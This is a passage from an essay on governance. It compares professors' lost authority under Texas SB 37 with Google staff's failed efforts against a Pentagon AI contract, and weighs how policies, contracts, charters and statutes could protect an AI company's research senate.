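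The more general argument is about accountability. Taxpayers support public universities, and they elect the governor who appoints the regents and the state senators who confirm them. They can't remove a professor who sits on a faculty senate, so if professors control the curriculum and choose their future colleagues, voters who dislike the results can't replace the people responsible. Legislators could also fairly point out that the AAUP's own model leaves the final decision to the board.

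This is a good argument for letting elected officials set a university's budget and general purpose, but a weaker one for letting the president's appointees judge a chemist's competence, because that requires knowledge of chemistry. Patrick's post, which called the Austin professors "looney Marxist" and told them to move to another state, gave the AAUP more reason for its long-standing fear of political interference.

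At a July 2026 hearing, invited university administrators told Texas state senators that they had seen few problems, and the committee's chair, Paul Bettencourt, cited record enrolment as proof that the feared disaster had not happened (Priest, 2026, *Increased scrutiny of Texas colleges detailed in hearing*). At a separate event beforehand, professors and students described self-censorship and said some people had left. Record enrolment doesn't show that professors still speak freely, because students may keep coming to a university whose professors have become more cautious.

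### After the 2026 elections

In November 2026, Texas Democrats took the governorship and the state House from Republicans, who kept the state Senate. Kyle Saunders (2026), in *Republicans Gave University Boards More Power*, noted that Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Iowa, but Republicans still held at least one legislative chamber in each state. SB 37 and Ohio's restrictions therefore remain in force, and any repeal has to pass a chamber that Republicans control.

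Both parties are focusing on appointments to the boards that the laws strengthened. The terms of about 20 Texas regents expire in 2027, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa will nominate their successors. In Ohio, outgoing Republican governor Mike DeWine appointed five new trustees after the election. In *UT's Right-Wingification Is Suddenly in Doubt*, Bingamon (2026) expected change at the University of Texas to take time.

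New regents could restore some of what professors lost even if the law stayed the same. SB 37 allows a board to change the size of a senate and, apparently, to let the faculty elect every member. Regents could also repeal the May 2026 rules on closing programmes. But they could not give a senate final authority over anything or let it choose its own officers.

The election supports the lawmakers' claim that voters can hold boards to account. It also means that whether a professor can safely offend the governor may depend on who won the last election, which is roughly the situation tenure was meant to prevent.

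### Google's promise on military AI

Google doesn't answer to voters, but the Pentagon is one of its customers. After the Project Maven protests of 2018, Google made a concession to staff by pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was company policy, so Google could withdraw it at any time. In February 2025 Google removed both limits from its published principles, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement.

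A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting the same terms. In late February 2026 he organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to prevent a deal that crossed the staff's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner counted about 250 signatures.

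In March, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, which had already abandoned one military contract under staff pressure.

The reluctance did not last. In late April, as news of a likely deal leaked, staff sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, an open letter against classified military work. Google signed the deal despite the letter. Turner reported more than 600 signatures, while Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported close to 600 at first and around a thousand by early May.

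The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use the government wanted. Google's terms appeared weaker than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

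Turner left Google over the agreement. He knew of one other person who had left over it by the summer, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who later published her employment contract, stopped work the day after the news by using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. None of these departures appears to have changed the agreement.

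Staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Google could therefore make the next protest harder to organise without breaking any promise. A research senate would at least give staff a place to meet, as long as the company did not control its membership or its mailing list.

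### Turner's review body

Between the petition and the open letter, Turner wrote a 25-page plan for governing military contracts. It proposed that Google's AI should not choose and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and that nobody should use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees would check contracts against these two standards.

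Turner designed the body to be easy for executives to accept. It would only advise, and a review could delay a contract by ten days at most. Google's cloud business, which sells to the government, would have two of the seven seats, although its staff would have to recuse themselves from reviews of their own deals.

| | Reasoned override in the charter | Turner's review body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Researchers elect them | The chief scientist appoints them |
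| Subject | Whether safety evidence is good enough | Whether military contracts meet the two standards |
| If leaders disagree | They give written reasons and let the senate reply before deciding | They can go ahead, and the override appears in a yearly report |
| Who finds out | The board and outside assessors see the arguments, and the public learns of the override | All of the company's AI staff |
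| Abolition | No special rule | Advance notice, and disclosure of any unresolved breaches |

Turner's design is weaker than a reasoned override during a dispute. Staff might learn of an override up to a year after the company had signed, when they could do little except resign. Because the chief scientist appoints the members, the body would also depend on one person's willingness to choose people who disagree with colleagues.

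Turner's rule on abolition is better than anything in the charter. A company that wanted to dissolve the body would have to reveal the breaches it had found and not fixed, and it would be most reluctant to do that when there were many. Google, by contrast, removed its 2018 pledge without first telling staff which contracts might violate it.

The petition, court brief, open letter and main contract terms appeared in press reports, and Turner has published a general version of his plan. Other parts of the story come only from Turner. He says he suggested over lunch in March that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. He also says that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan, that they had not done so by the time Google signed, and that managers had assured him Google would not accept such a deal. He chose not to quote private conversations,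 so outsiders can't check these claims.

The review body could not have blocked the agreement even if Google had adopted the plan. It could have told Dean and Pichai that the contract failed both standards, and other staff would have learned within a year that the two had ignored this finding. That might have made the decision more embarrassing, but Google had already shown that it could tolerate considerable embarrassment.

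### Google's position

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue. It has also called providing its commercial models on standard terms a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis defended the 2025 change by arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that companies therefore needed to work with governments. He said the underlying principle, that benefits should substantially outweigh the risk of harm, had not changed.

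Google also had practical reasons not to refuse. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so a refusal by Google would probably not have kept AI out of classified systems. Refusing could also have been expensive, as it was proving to be for Anthropic. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in September 2026, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Google's internal reviews can stop some projects. Bloomberg reported that the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone contest in February 2026 after an ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

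Hassabis has a deeper objection to formal safeguards. DeepMind's founders tried for years to negotiate a more independent legal structure within Google, and failed. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years in advance would draw lines in the wrong places. He decided he could do more by earning Google's trust and taking part in its decisions.

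A review board might fail under enough pressure. But an executive taking part in the discussions faces the same pressure, and staff can't see how hard the executive resisted. A board that gave in would at least leave a record of its advice.

### Ways to make authority harder to revoke

The next table compares five places where a company could put a researcher's protection or a senate's powers. The times are rough estimates.

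| | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who can enforce it | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policy | Executives or the board | A day | Usually nobody outside the company | Not applicable |
| Employment contract | The company and the employee together, or the company alone for new staff | Days | The employee | Months or years |
| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders | Days if a few people hold the votes, otherwise months | Shareholders and directors | Weeks for an urgent court order |
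| Regulatory agreement | The regulator and the company together | Weeks | The regulator | Weeks to years |
| Statute | The legislature | Months, or never if its chambers disagree | Officials, and employees if the law lets them sue | Months or years |

Company policy gives little protection, as two OpenAI teams show. OpenAI created its mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it less than eighteen months later. An earlier team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, lasted ten months, even though OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Nobody outside the company could have enforced either arrangement. A developer can make a policy somewhat stronger by putting it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The state's attorney general can then seek penalties if the company ignores the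 policy. The company can still change it, but must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

An employment contract protects a person better than it protects an institution. A court can award money to an evaluator whom the company dismissed without a hearing, but it is unlikely to order the company to maintain a senate. A contract for a fixed term, such as four years, would also be safer than a general promise of job security. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers continued employment as long as its business did not change in certain ways, then later withdrew the promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer can end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits.

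Someone also has to want to enforce the contract. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a term barring military use of its technology when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Hassabis was one of the people best placed to insist on that term, and he came to support the change.

Delaware law allows a company's charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, though they might then owe directors' duties too. Changing the charter normally takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. A company could also give an outside body a special share with a veto over any change to the senate's powers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold such a share. Researchers could not enforce the charter merely as employees, but those who owned shares might be able to sue.

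The same people may control both steps, which weakens the protection. Anthropic's founders control the general vote but not a majority of the board, so they would ordinarily need at least one of the Trust's directors to support a change. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. If so, the protection depends on the employees' judgement.

OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave officials outside the company a role in enforcement. An attorney general can demand documents and go to court, which no researcher can do alone. But researchers can't make an attorney general act, and both attorneys general are elected. A successor with different priorities could let the commitments lapse without formally ending them.

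Statute is the best protection for shared authority against a company's owners, because a company can't repeal a law. Germany's Codetermination Act of 1976 gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side can win a tied vote. The act has lasted fifty years, but some companies avoid it by choosing a different legal form.

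Statute gives much less protection against a government. Wisconsin put tenure and professors' role in governance into state law in the 1970s. In 2015 the legislature removed tenure from the law and reduced the professors' role to advice, and the regents then adopted a tenure policy that they could change themselves. In Texas, the old faculty senates ended less than five months after the state Senate first voted on SB 37. The difficulty of changing a law now protects SB 37 as much as it would protect a law that preserved senates.

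### How much delay is enough

A company would be wiser to make an untried research senate slow to abolish than to make it permanent, since the first version might have too many members or block too many safe models. A dispute over one release may last three weeks, so a senate that takes six months to abolish would outlast it.

Suppose a senate finds the evidence for a new model inadequate, and the chief executive decides to abolish the senate. If it exists only under company policy, the chief executive could end the dispute at once with a memo. Now suppose the charter requires six months' notice, a report on the senate's unresolved objections and the agreement of an outside trust, and senior evaluators have fixed-term contracts. The chief executive can still propose abolition, but the senate will rule on this model and probably the next one. Directors will read its objections before they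 vote, and the evaluators will still have their jobs.

Shared authority would restrain executives and investors much more than a government. Officials could threaten the company's contracts or, as with Anthropic, declare it a security risk, and the company might then give in to their demands while leaving the senate in place. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a risk. Officials could say the same about a group of researchers with the power to hold up a military release, particularly if they don't know who its members are or what it might object to next.
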